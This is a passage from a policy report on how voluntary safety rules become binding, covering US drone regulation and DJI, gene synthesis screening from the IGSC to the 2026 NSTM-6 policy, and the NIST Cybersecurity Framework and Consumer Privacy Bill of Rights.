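In July 2026 the FCC proposed to close that gap for nine companies, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Owners could still fly the drones they already had. Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, reports that the proposed ban would cover DJI models with thermal cameras, laser scanners or spraying equipment, and that the FCC was taking comments until 2 September.

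DJI is also fighting its place on a Pentagon list of companies that allegedly support China's military. On 14 August an appeals court ordered a lower court to reconsider the case (Godoy and Freifeld, 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The listing bars the Defense Department from contracting with DJI, and from 2027 a broader ban will stop the department from buying DJI products through third parties.

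Imports had collapsed before the FCC acted.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hobby registrations a month | 6,053 | 5,810 | 4,782 |
| Imported drones up to 250 grams | 655,700 | 310,000 | 9,500 |
| Imported drones from 250 grams to 25 kilograms | 373,800 | 155,000 | about 42,000 |

The FAA also gives 85,500 for the last cell, but the lower figure matches its totals by country. It attributes the decline partly to people giving up a hobby they took up during the pandemic and partly to higher prices. Federal efforts to reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers probably contributed.

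The FCC's action shows that the government had a point of control over drones all along, because nearly every consumer drone needed the agency's authorisation. Congress could have given the FAA a similar power to require geofencing as a condition of sale. The 2012 ban would have complicated this, but it did not cover commercial drones, and DJI sold the same machines to hobbyists and commercial operators.

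### Did the ban cause the delay?

The ban delayed some rules. Because of it, the FAA lost its register of hobbyists for seven months, and until October 2018 the agency could not require remote identification from everyone. But full enforcement of that requirement came almost five and a half years after the repeal, so most of the wait was for drafting, comments, technical standards and manufacturing. The commercial rules took four and a half years even though no ban applied to them. The FAA could move quickly when the task was simple, as it did with the register.

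The European Union had no similar ban, but until 2018 EU law left drones under 150 kilograms to national governments, which was another kind of legal obstacle. The EU adopted common rules in 2019, and they applied from the end of 2020. The rules depend on a flight's risk, not its purpose, so a hobbyist and a wedding photographer with the same drone follow the same basic rules. Owners must register drones that weigh 250 grams or more, and lighter ones with a camera unless they are toys. Model-aircraft clubs can get a separate authorisation from their national regulator. Most new drones above 250 grams have had to broadcast identification since January 2024, about ten weeks before the United States began full enforcement.

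France is a better test of what a government could do without such obstacles. It adopted national drone rules in 2012, passed a further law in 2016, and from 2020 required drones of 800 grams or more to broadcast an identity signal. The requirement took effect nearly four years before American enforcement, although it exempted many popular drones. This suggests that the American ban and its aftermath delayed the United States by a few years, but that even a determined government needed about four years to get from a law to a working system.

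The hobby code stopped covering most flyers because the Phantom could take off from anywhere, not because of the speed of growth or the ban. If the new buyers had needed a club's field, even a million of them would have encountered the AMA's rules on their first day, though the clubs might have struggled to accommodate them. Rapid growth made the loss matter sooner, since the FAA had to deal directly with hundreds of thousands of people instead of one association. DJI's blocks worked for over a decade in the same fast-growing market, and ended because the company chose to end them.

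### The four figures for consumer drones

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Technology left its first holders | 2013 |
| First voluntary rule | 1981, or 1972 if the earlier FAA notice counts |
| First enforced binding rule | 2016 for commercial flights, 2017 for hobbyists |
| Coverage when the hobby rule took effect | Perhaps half of hobby drones |

The first date is the release of the Phantom, although skilled hobbyists were already building similar machines. The FAA wrote the 1981 rule for hobbyists to follow voluntarily, and most of the self-regulation came from the AMA's code. The 2017 date is when Congress gave the register a secure legal basis. If the test is a rule that lets the authorities identify a drone in flight, the date is 2024.

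The commercial rules came 35 years after the 1981 advice, but only three years after the Phantom. Practitioners' 32-year head start did not help much, because the people who wrote the voluntary rules were a different group from the people who later needed them.

The share of hobbyist drones covered by registration can only be guessed, because the figures are weak. The 764,830 registered hobbyists probably owned about 890,000 drones, based on the FAA's long-run average of 1.16 each. The FAA had expected hobbyists to buy 1.9 million drones in 2016 alone, which would mean that fewer than half were covered, but its sales forecasts were generally too high.

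## Screening by suppliers: gene synthesis

DJI could keep drones away from airports because it made most drones, and its flight blocks ended when it chose to remove them. Companies that make DNA to order hold a similar position in biology. About 200 firms worldwide sell gene-length DNA, and the leading ones checked their orders for dangerous material for years without any law requiring it. On 5 November 2026 the US government announced that researchers with federal life sciences funding will have to buy DNA from suppliers whose checks pass an official test.

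### What suppliers sell and what they check

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, which biologists write as letters. A customer sends a supplier a sequence, and the supplier builds the chain and ships it. Short single strands, called oligonucleotides, are the simpler product. Gene-length pieces are harder to make without errors, and an order typically costs $70 to $210. Researchers use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies. Some laboratories own a benchtop synthesizer, which makes DNA on site.

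Synthetic DNA could help somebody rebuild a dangerous virus, so suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous germs and toxins, and an expert usually reviews any match. Staff also check that the customer works at a real laboratory and is not on a sanctions list. A match can come from a legitimate order, since vaccine developers also need pieces of dangerous viruses. The supplier may ask what the order is for, refuse it or report it to the authorities.

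Comparing sequences is cheap, and free software exists for it, but checking customers costs more. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check cost $1.18. If a customer places a single gene-length order, the human check adds 7 to 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted check adds less than 2 per cent.

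### From the polio experiment to a consortium

In 2002 scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without any natural virus. Eckard Wimmer, who led the work, told the New York Times that it was a warning about what terrorists might do. The synthetic DNA cost $300,000, and IFP puts the price today at under $1,000.

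A few suppliers had already begun to screen. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, agreed after the anthrax letters of 2001 to test software that compared orders with the government's list of dangerous germs and toxins. The industry gained another reason to organise in 2004, when Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that filling an ordinary order might be a serious crime.

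In June 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-letter fragment of the smallpox genome, which has about 185,000 letters, and had it delivered to a house in London. Scientists had advised the reporter on making it harmless. The story showed that many suppliers screened orders only sometimes or not at all. That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

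In 2009 suppliers argued over how thorough the checks should be. An association of German firms had drafted a code under which human experts would examine the closest match to each order. Two of the largest suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences, with no review by human experts. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the cheaper method was weaker than what many firms were already doing, and its backers had withdrawn it by September. On 19 November GeneArt, DNA2.0, Blue Heron and two other firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Its members agreed to screen every order, have an expert review possible matches, verify customers, and keep records for eight years.

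Screening was becoming a heavier burden as the price of DNA fell, so the cheap method could have spread if rivals had felt forced to match it. It failed within months, probably because the market had so few major suppliers that each could see what the others were doing. The threat of regulation also played a part. Epstein and colleagues write that suppliers acted partly to make sure that any government requirements would be well reasoned. Unlike chemical companies, which have used voluntary codes to prevent legislation, these suppliers expected a law and wanted to influence it.

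### Guidance, a funding condition and a reversal

In December 2006 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended mandatory screening standards and proposed that federal grantees buy only from suppliers that met them. The next year the government set up a working group, which preferred voluntary guidance because it would be easy to update and would not need a new regulator.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued that guidance on 12 October 2010. It asked sellers of double-stranded DNA to check customers for warning signs, compare orders with sequences from regulated germs and toxins, and call the FBI if they could not resolve a concern. Some in the industry thought this standard was lower than their own. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, a research centre, found that most suppliers complied. Federal grantees made up a very large share of American customers,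 and the report noted that a condition on their grants would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen, but the government did not impose one for another nine years.

Even revising the voluntary guidance took years. In January 2018, Canadian researchers reported building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. The White House started a review that year, but it lapsed. HHS asked for comments in August 2020 and finished the new guidance, which was still voluntary, in 2023. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the HHS office for health emergencies, explains that the guidance extended the recommendations to customers, resellers and makers of benchtop machines.

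In October 2023 President Biden signed an order on artificial intelligence that also covered synthetic biology, and six months later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Anyone who took federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that attested to their own compliance with the framework. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the requirements were due to begin on 26 April 2025 for sequences of 200 nucleotides or more, and the minimum length was to fall to 50 in October 2026.

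The framework influenced suppliers outside the United States. IFP spoke to a German firm that had bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the framework's first requirements were due to start, he ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. His order also asked for stronger enforcement of screening and for ways to cover research without federal funding. But the replacement came 15 months after the deadline, and in the meantime grantees and suppliers did not know which rules would apply to them.

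### The policy of November 2026

The replacement is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, known as NSTM-6. It covers purchases of synthetic nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and benchtop machines by organisations that receive federal life sciences funding, directly or through another recipient. These organisations will have to buy from companies on a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", which HHS will keep with the Department of Agriculture, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

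A supplier will have to do four things to get on the list:

1. Send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, has verified.
2. Check who the customer is.
3. Report flagged orders to the federal authorities.
4. Keep records for at least eight years.

The main change from 2024 is that suppliers can no longer simply declare that they screen. IFP reports that, in tests after the 2024 framework, some suppliers who claimed to screen did not do it well enough. NIST will now write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test screening services and suppliers with simulated orders.

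| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | The supplier's own statement | Verification against NIST standards |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 nucleotides |
| Benchtop machines | Rules on their sale | Rules on their sale, and on what each machine may make |
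| Who reports suspicious orders | Suppliers | Suppliers and screening services |

Benchtop machines weaken a system that relies on suppliers, because a laboratory that owns one no longer has to order its DNA. Under NSTM-6, a new machine must therefore have a built-in check that blocks any job a verified screening service has not authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. The manufacturer keeps some control after the sale, much as DJI did with its no-fly zones. DJI could remove its blocks whenever it chose, whereas a manufacturer that removed this check would lose its federally funded customers.

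The penalties fall on the buyers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the government will tie compliance to payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. A violation can end a grant immediately and bar the offender from federal funding for up to five years. One researcher's purchase can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories buy.

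The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days and apply in full from October 2027. NIST has a lot to do by then, and its duties depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, also approved of the policy, but he found some key wording vague and expected it to create much more work for university biosafety officers.

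### What the policy leaves out

NSTM-6 does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals who buy DNA with their own money. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Agencies are supposed to apply the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI notes that it gives them no means of doing so. The NIH Guidelines of 1976, an earlier condition on grants, also did not bind laboratories that took no federal money.

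The gap matters less if suppliers use one screening system for all customers. A supplier with both kinds of customer may well do so, since it has to pay for a verified service anyway. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has no reason to pay for one, and it can charge less than firms that do.

A future president can also change or withdraw the policy without Congress, as Trump did with its predecessor, and its text calls for a review at least every four years. Suppliers deciding whether to invest in better checks have already seen one set of federal requirements disappear within days of its start date.

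Machines already in laboratories keep working. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity scholar at Johns Hopkins University, pointed out that the policy applies only in the United States and that synthetic DNA is not the only route to a dangerous germ. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics.

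### Bills in Congress and rules abroad

On 29 January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* explains that the bill would require every supplier selling to American customers to screen, whoever pays for the order, and would set up audits and tests with simulated attacks. A bipartisan House bill, H.R. 10197, addresses the same gap. NTI wants sponsors to merge the two into a law that also covers resellers and manufacturers of benchtop machines. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would have one year to write binding rules, and NIST would test whether screening services can recognise AI-designed sequences. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its current term ends in early January 2027, sponsors will have to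 reintroduce them.

NTI has long been an advocate on this subject. In 2020, NTI and the World Economic Forum called for the international screening system that now offers free software. But NTI's account of NSTM-6's gaps is consistent with what the policy's academic critics told *Science*.

Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count 3 federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 between 2022 and early 2026. Most of the 18 are reports, strategies, letters or bills that never passed, and only the 2024 framework put a direct requirement on buyers.

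| Place | Main measure | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NSTM-6 (November 2026) | Buyers with federal life sciences funding, in full from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance (October 2024) | No, though a 2025 government strategy made mandatory screening a priority |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act (December 2025) | Not yet; would cover everyone who sells or makes synthetic nucleic acids in the EU |
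| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Not yet; stalled by a dispute over genetically modified organisms |
| China | No national screening rule | No, though large suppliers such as BGI belong to the IGSC |

The European proposal is the strictest of these. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk and could fine them up to 5 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. The British government has less power to enforce its guidance, which is not a condition of funding. IFP cites an estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, mostly by making a pandemic less likely. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed probability of a deliberate pandemic, which nobody can measure.

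### How much screening is enough

Voluntary screening covers only some suppliers, and partial coverage may provide very little protection. In 2025, IFP worked with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande to model this. The model follows an imaginary attacker who wants gene-length DNA. The attacker may give up, or the police may intervene, before the first order. Otherwise the attacker reaches a supplier that may or may not screen orders, and whose screening may or may not work. A supplier that catches the order may report it, and an attacker whom nobody has stopped can try again. The model assigns a probability to each step.

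In the model, the benefit of screening barely changes when the share of suppliers that screen rises from 10 to 20 per cent, but it grows rapidly once the share passes 50 to 60 per cent. The paper sets a target of more than 80 per cent by 2030, with 90 per cent of suppliers able to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It notes that 80 per cent is not a sharp threshold.

A much simpler version shows why the benefit comes late. Let c be the share of suppliers that screen, e the chance that screening catches a dangerous order, and q the chance that a refused attacker is arrested or gives up. If the attacker picks suppliers at random, one attempt succeeds with probability

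s = 1 − c × e

and the chance of succeeding eventually is

P = s / (s + q × (1 − s))

The bottom line of the fraction adds up the two ways an attempt can end the story, success or a refusal that stops the attacker. Every other attempt leads to another try. With invented values of 0.9 for e and 0.5 for q, the results are:

| Suppliers that screen | Chance that the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
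| None | 100% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 40% | 78% |
| 60% | 63% |
| 80% | 44% |
| All | 18% |

The first 20 percentage points of coverage reduce the attacker's chances by 10 points, and the last 20 reduce them by 26. An attacker who can keep trying usually finds a gap when there are many. This version has no sharp bend at 50 or 60 per cent. IFP's model also varies deterrence and the chance of arrest, which probably makes its curve bend more. The appendix lists the steps but not the probabilities, though Sentinel Bio supplies the model on request.

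Partial screening depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen. If they knew, coverage of 80 per cent would be little better than none. IFP therefore wants governments to keep attackers uncertain and warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen. But NSTM-6 depends on such a list, because grantees have to know where they may buy. A law requiring every supplier to screen would largely remove this conflict, because a list of all suppliers would not help an attacker find one that doesn't screen.

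The paper cites LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police recover stolen cars. Thefts fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars had one. This supports the idea that uncertainty deters, but it fits poorly with the paper's model, in which low coverage achieves almost nothing. The results probably differ because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a transmitter, whereas somebody planning an attack needs to succeed only once.

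IFP, which produced the figures, wants a mandate and helped to organise a campaign for one, and Sentinel Bio has funded a developer of screening tools. No one is known to have made a weapon from synthetic DNA, so the model's probabilities can't be tested against real attacks. The simple version suggests that the general shape is sound, but the 50 to 60 per cent threshold comes from assumptions, not measurement.

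IFP's model also counts companies, not orders. According to a podcast transcript on Podchaser, about 80 per cent of the industry had joined the IGSC by the time of the 2024 framework. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) count more than 700 suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids worldwide and report that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of them. Both figures can be right if the big firms joined and the small ones did not. The share of orders is the right measure for preventing careless mistakes, but the share of companies matters more for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can choose a supplier with few customers.

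### Foreign suppliers and small firms

About 25 per cent of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, 33 per cent in China and 11 per cent in the EU. If American and EU laws covered only domestic suppliers, 36 per cent of the world's suppliers would have to screen, well below IFP's threshold. The laws would be enough only if they also covered foreign firms that sell in those markets, as S. 3741 would.

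Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American screening rules could affect roughly half of all orders for synthetic DNA, because buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 per cent of the world's purchases and foreign suppliers would not want to lose them. However, a foreign firm could screen only its American orders. Zakaria and colleagues add that many suppliers in poorer countries have no screening mandate because their governments have not yet considered the issue, not because anyone opposes screening. Those firms might respond more readily to free tools and advice than to the threat of losing American sales.

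Rules can also protect the companies that helped to write them. Mehta and Hopkins, who favour a mandate, warn that large suppliers stand to gain from regulation because they can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The consortium's members already have the experience, staff and software that a new firm would have to acquire. Mehta and Hopkins suggest public NIST standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that a small supplier can pay for each check instead of building its own system. They also warn that requiring outside services before NIST has reliable tests could shrink the market and make screening a formality.

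Their remedy creates another difficulty because nearly all the outside screening services are American. Mehta and Hopkins present this as a chance to build an export industry, but a Chinese or Indian supplier may be less willing to send its customers' orders through an American company, particularly when relations between the governments are poor. Some newer services compare orders in encrypted form, which would ease that worry.

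### Why suppliers and AI companies asked for a law

On 3 June 2026 life scientists, security experts, former White House officials and the heads of leading AI companies published an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reproduces it. The signatories included David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, and Sam Altman of OpenAI. Two think tanks, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, organised the letter.

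Suppliers had been asking for legislation for some time. Twist and Ginkgo, two large American firms, had endorsed bills that built on the 2024 framework. They want a law because of the free-rider problem. A supplier that screens pays for every check and can lose a legitimate customer by wrongly flagging an order. It gets little credit for preventing an attack, and if one did happen, investigators might struggle to trace the DNA to its maker. A federal law would impose the cost of screening on every supplier. It would also spare them from following different rules in each state, since legislators in California and New York have introduced their own bills.

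AI company heads worried instead that attackers' lack of expertise may stop protecting the public. The signatories wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but conceded that the evidence about present risks is "genuinely mixed". In a trial that Sentinel Bio helped to fund, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Those with AI models from mid-2025 did no better than the others on the full set of tasks needed to make a virus. They did better on 16 of the 17 individual tasks, though, and models have improved a great deal since. If advice becomes easy to get, the remaining obstacles are physical. IFP's review of more than 200 places to intervene found none more promising than synthetic DNA.

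AI companies also gain from the proposal, because screening DNA orders costs them nothing and moves part of the work of preventing misuse to another industry. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and scientists with no stake in AI had made it for twenty years. But the companies' support for rules on DNA suppliers is little evidence of whether they would accept equally strict rules on their own products.

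### Was seventeen years too slow?

The IGSC announced its protocol on 19 November 2009, and NSTM-6 came almost exactly seventeen years later. By comparison, NIH took less than two years to make the biologists' 1974 letter a condition of grants. The difficulty of building an institution explains little of the difference, because federal agencies already had money to which they could attach conditions, leading suppliers were already screening, and an advisory board had proposed the condition in 2006. After the White House decided to act in October 2023, it produced a framework in six months.

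Binding rules were delayed because there was little demand for them. Nobody had been hurt, officials liked the flexibility of voluntary guidance, and early surveys suggested that it was working. Some biologists also doubted the danger, arguing that building a virus takes practical skill that people cannot learn from a published sequence. Screening kept control of the market even as the price of DNA fell enormously, contrary to what a theory based on speed alone would predict. This was because gene-length synthesis remained difficult and the number of firms stayed small enough for officials to list. An agency that can deal with 200 companies does not have to keep up with the many thousands of scientists who buy from them.

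That is a good argument for points of control, but a weaker one for the success of screening. According to IFP's paper, in 2025 a supplier sent a short fragment of the Ebola virus's genome to the office shared by the paper's authors without asking any questions, nineteen years after the Guardian's purchase. Unpublished tests reviewed for the paper also showed that screening was inadequate across the industry. The difficulty of biology, and the small number of people who want to carry out an attack, may have done more to prevent one than anyone's checks, and the seventeen years passed safely partly through luck.

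The number of suppliers that need to screen orders may not stay small. Up to five times as many companies make oligonucleotides as make gene-length DNA. Benchtop machines could weaken screening more, because every laboratory with one becomes its own supplier. Few exist today, though they are on course to make longer sequences. IFP thinks it would be far easier to build checks into new machines now than to modify thousands of old ones later. NSTM-6 does this for federally funded buyers while there are still few machines, so in this case, at least, the government is acting early.

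### The four figures for gene synthesis

| Figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Technology left its first holders | About 1999 |
| First voluntary rule | 2009 |
| First enforced binding rule | None yet; NSTM-6 applies in full from October 2027 |
| Expected coverage when that rule takes effect | About three-quarters of American customers, and perhaps a quarter of world purchases |

The first date is the founding of Blue Heron, one of the early companies to sell genes to order, although short strands were on sale before that. Individual firms screened from about 2001, but suppliers first adopted common written protocols that lasted in 2009. If NSTM-6 keeps to its timetable, the build-up from 2009 will have taken eighteen years. Counting California's 2022 statute on gene synthesis purchases by its public universities would shorten that to thirteen years for those campuses.

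The coverage figures are based on an estimate that federally funded organisations make up about three-quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA. Multiplying that by the American share of world purchases gives between 22 and 30 per cent of world purchases, if federally funded customers buy as much on average as other American customers. Coverage is probably higher than this because many suppliers screen all their customers, though the policy does not require it.

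## How voluntary rules become binding

Suppliers of synthetic DNA had shared written screening rules for more than fourteen years before the US government first tried to make screening a condition of research money, and the rules had become no harder to ignore in that time. A voluntary rule becomes binding when it is adopted by someone who controls something others need, such as money, customers, a licence or protection from lawsuits. This happens in five main ways.

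| Route | What usually starts it | Who has to act | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition on grants | A funder fears blame for work it pays for | One agency | Work the government does not fund |
| Government purchasing | Officials want safer goods for their own use | Government buyers | Firms that don't sell to the government, and buyers who don't check |
| Legal recognition of a private body | A scandal shows that the body cannot police its members alone | A legislature once, then a supervising agency | The body favours its members, or the supervisor loses interest |
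| Courts and safe-harbour laws | Somebody suffers harm and sues | Judges, or a legislature for a safe harbour | Harm that victims cannot trace or that no firm could pay for |
| Direct legislation | An accident, or the prospect of a stricter rule | A legislature, then an agency | Opponents can block it, and mistakes are hard to correct |

A funder or a buyer can act fastest, as NIH did with recombinant DNA, because it only has to decide how to spend its own money. Purchasing can reach further than grants, since a company may find it cheaper to make one product for everybody than a separate one for the government. But this works only if private customers accept the product, and hardly any bought the Clipper chip. Officials also have to check that suppliers follow the rules. For years the Pentagon let suppliers vouch for their own compliance with its rules on protecting sensitive information,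 and it began phasing in a certification scheme only in November 2025.

Legal recognition suits an industry that already has a working private body, because the law can keep that body's staff and rules and put a public agency over it, as Congress did with the stock exchanges in 1934. American power companies formed a council in the 1960s to write reliability standards for the grid, and the standards stayed voluntary for decades. After a blackout in August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, Congress provided in 2005 for a body that could fine companies under a federal regulator's supervision, and the council took on that role. Recognition without supervision is weaker, as the 2012 law on model aircraft showed.

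Courts can give a voluntary code legal force without any official deciding to adopt it. In a negligence case, a judge or jury decides what reasonable care would have been, and often looks at what similar companies do. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that a practice can therefore become a legal standard once it is common and experts agree that it is sensible, even if some firms never adopted it. But a court can still find a company negligent when it followed common industry practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable after the barges they were towing sank in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, although few tug companies supplied radios at the time.

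A company's own promises can also bind it. As Thierer describes, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has brought hundreds of cases over privacy and data security, partly to hold companies to what they had told the public. Companies can avoid this risk by promising less.

A safe-harbour law names a code in advance and gives any firm that follows it a defence if somebody sues. Following the code is optional, and the defence is the reward for doing so. The defence is worth little to firms that do not expect lawsuits, for example because victims could not find out who had harmed them.

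Legislatures often write technical rules by copying a private code into law. The National Fire Protection Association, a private standards body, published a hydrogen safety code in 2011, and California put it into the state fire code in 2014. After hydraulic fracturing spread, several states did the same with the oil industry's standards for building wells. Legal scholars who study emerging industries argue that self-regulation can help them grow. Investors want to know what rules they will face, and they can learn this from an industry code before any legislature acts. The scholars also find that self-regulation works best when public agencies stay involved, for instance by pointing out gaps between competing codes.

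The argument is strongest for an industry like hydrogen, where pipelines, pumps and vehicles have to fit together. Companies will write and follow common standards if they cannot sell anything without them. They don't have that reason to adopt a safety rule that only costs them money, so evidence about technical standards doesn't help much in predicting whether firms will restrain themselves.

### The NIST Cybersecurity Framework

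A cybersecurity bill failed in the US Senate in 2012. In February 2013 President Obama ordered NIST, the federal measurement agency, to develop voluntary guidance for the companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in February 2014. It sorts the work into five functions: identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A hospital, for example, would list its computers, limit who can log in, watch for break-ins, plan how to contain one and keep backups of patients' records. The framework sets no minimum level of security. Each organisation compares its current security with the level it wants and works to close the gap.

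Liu (2026), in *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, describes what happened next. An act of Congress in 2014 confirmed NIST's role but kept the framework voluntary. Federal agencies already had to follow FISMA, an information security law that made a named official in each agency responsible for its programme and required a yearly audit by its inspector general. In 2016 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the Department of Homeland Security rearranged the audit questions under the framework's five functions, so agencies were answering questions in the framework's terms before anyone had ordered them to use it.

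The White House's *Executive Order 13800* (2017), issued on 11 May 2017, states that, "effective immediately", every agency head "shall use" the framework. It gave agencies 90 days to report on the risks they had accepted and how they would put the framework into practice. OMB issued instructions eight days later. C4ISRNET's *OMB tells agency leaders how to meet cyber executive order* (2017) reports that they were meant to reduce the burden by building on the information agencies already submitted under FISMA. The change from voluntary guidance to binding duty had taken three years and three months.

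Congress did not have to pass a new law because an existing one, FISMA, had already created the officials, the audits and OMB's right to ask questions. The change of president did not interrupt the process. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order President Trump signed echoed proposals from the previous administration.

The duty is less strict than "shall use" suggests. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, and it depends on Congress providing the money. Liu argues that the budget process made the duty effective, because OMB could question or cut the technology requests of agencies that did badly. But cutting the security budget of an agency with poor security would make little sense, and the order also required OMB to plan for "unmet budgetary needs", so a bad report could bring an agency more money. Either way, agencies had a reason to describe their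 problems in the framework's terms.

A year later OMB and the Department of Homeland Security published the first assessment under the order. OMB's *Federal Cybersecurity Risk Determination Report and Action Plan* (2018) rated 96 agencies on 76 measures. It found 25 to be managing their risks, 59 at risk and 12 at high risk. In 38 per cent of the incidents that compromised government information or systems in the 2016 financial year, agencies could not identify how the attacker got in. Some of the audit data predated the order, so the results mainly show where agencies started and do not show whether making the framework compulsory improved security.

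The framework also spread outside the government. Liu reports that federal contracts extended it to suppliers. However, the main rule for defence suppliers specifies a different, more detailed NIST document. Liu also reports that Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states wrote the framework into safe-harbour laws for organisations facing lawsuits over data breaches. According to Thierer, insurers encouraged firms to adopt the framework by offering lower premiums.

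However, the framework is still voluntary for private infrastructure companies as a whole. NIST wrote it for them, but it became binding on federal agencies instead. In 2017 the White House described this as holding agencies to the standards it had recommended for private industry.

### The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights

In February 2012 the Obama administration published the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which was a list of seven principles rather than a bill. Under these principles, people should have control over their data, clear information about its use, and the ability to see and correct it. Companies should keep it secure, collect only what they need, use it in ways that fit the context in which people gave it, and be accountable for their conduct. The administration planned for companies and privacy groups to negotiate codes of conduct, which the FTC could enforce against firms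 that adopted them, and for Congress to put the principles into law.

The negotiations had modest results. According to Thierer, a Commerce Department agency held its first meeting in July 2012 and a year later had a code on how mobile apps should tell users about data collection. In June 2015 the privacy groups walked out of talks on facial recognition because they wanted companies to accept comprehensive limits. Technical negotiators were meanwhile working on "Do Not Track", a browser setting that would let people refuse tracking by websites and advertisers. The effort failed because industry and privacy advocates could not agree on what the setting should require.

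On 27 February 2015 the White House released a draft law, the *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act* (2015). It proposed basic protections, which companies could meet through "enforceable codes of conduct developed by diverse stakeholders". According to Cooley's *President Obama Issues Discussion Draft for Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act*, the law would have covered any entity that handled personal data in interstate commerce, and the FTC and state attorneys general would have enforced it.

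Few people liked the draft. *White House releases draft bill to protect consumer data privacy* (Rampton, 2015) reported that technology companies thought it would hurt innovation, while privacy groups thought it too weak. Consumer groups had welcomed the 2012 principles, but the *Group Consumer Privacy Letter to President Obama* (Consumer Federation of America, 2015) complained that the draft "falls short of that promise". Critics feared that it would override stronger state laws and require the FTC to review hundreds of codes. According to a commentary on the legal news site JD Supra, many were also dismayed that the White House had not involved them in the drafting.

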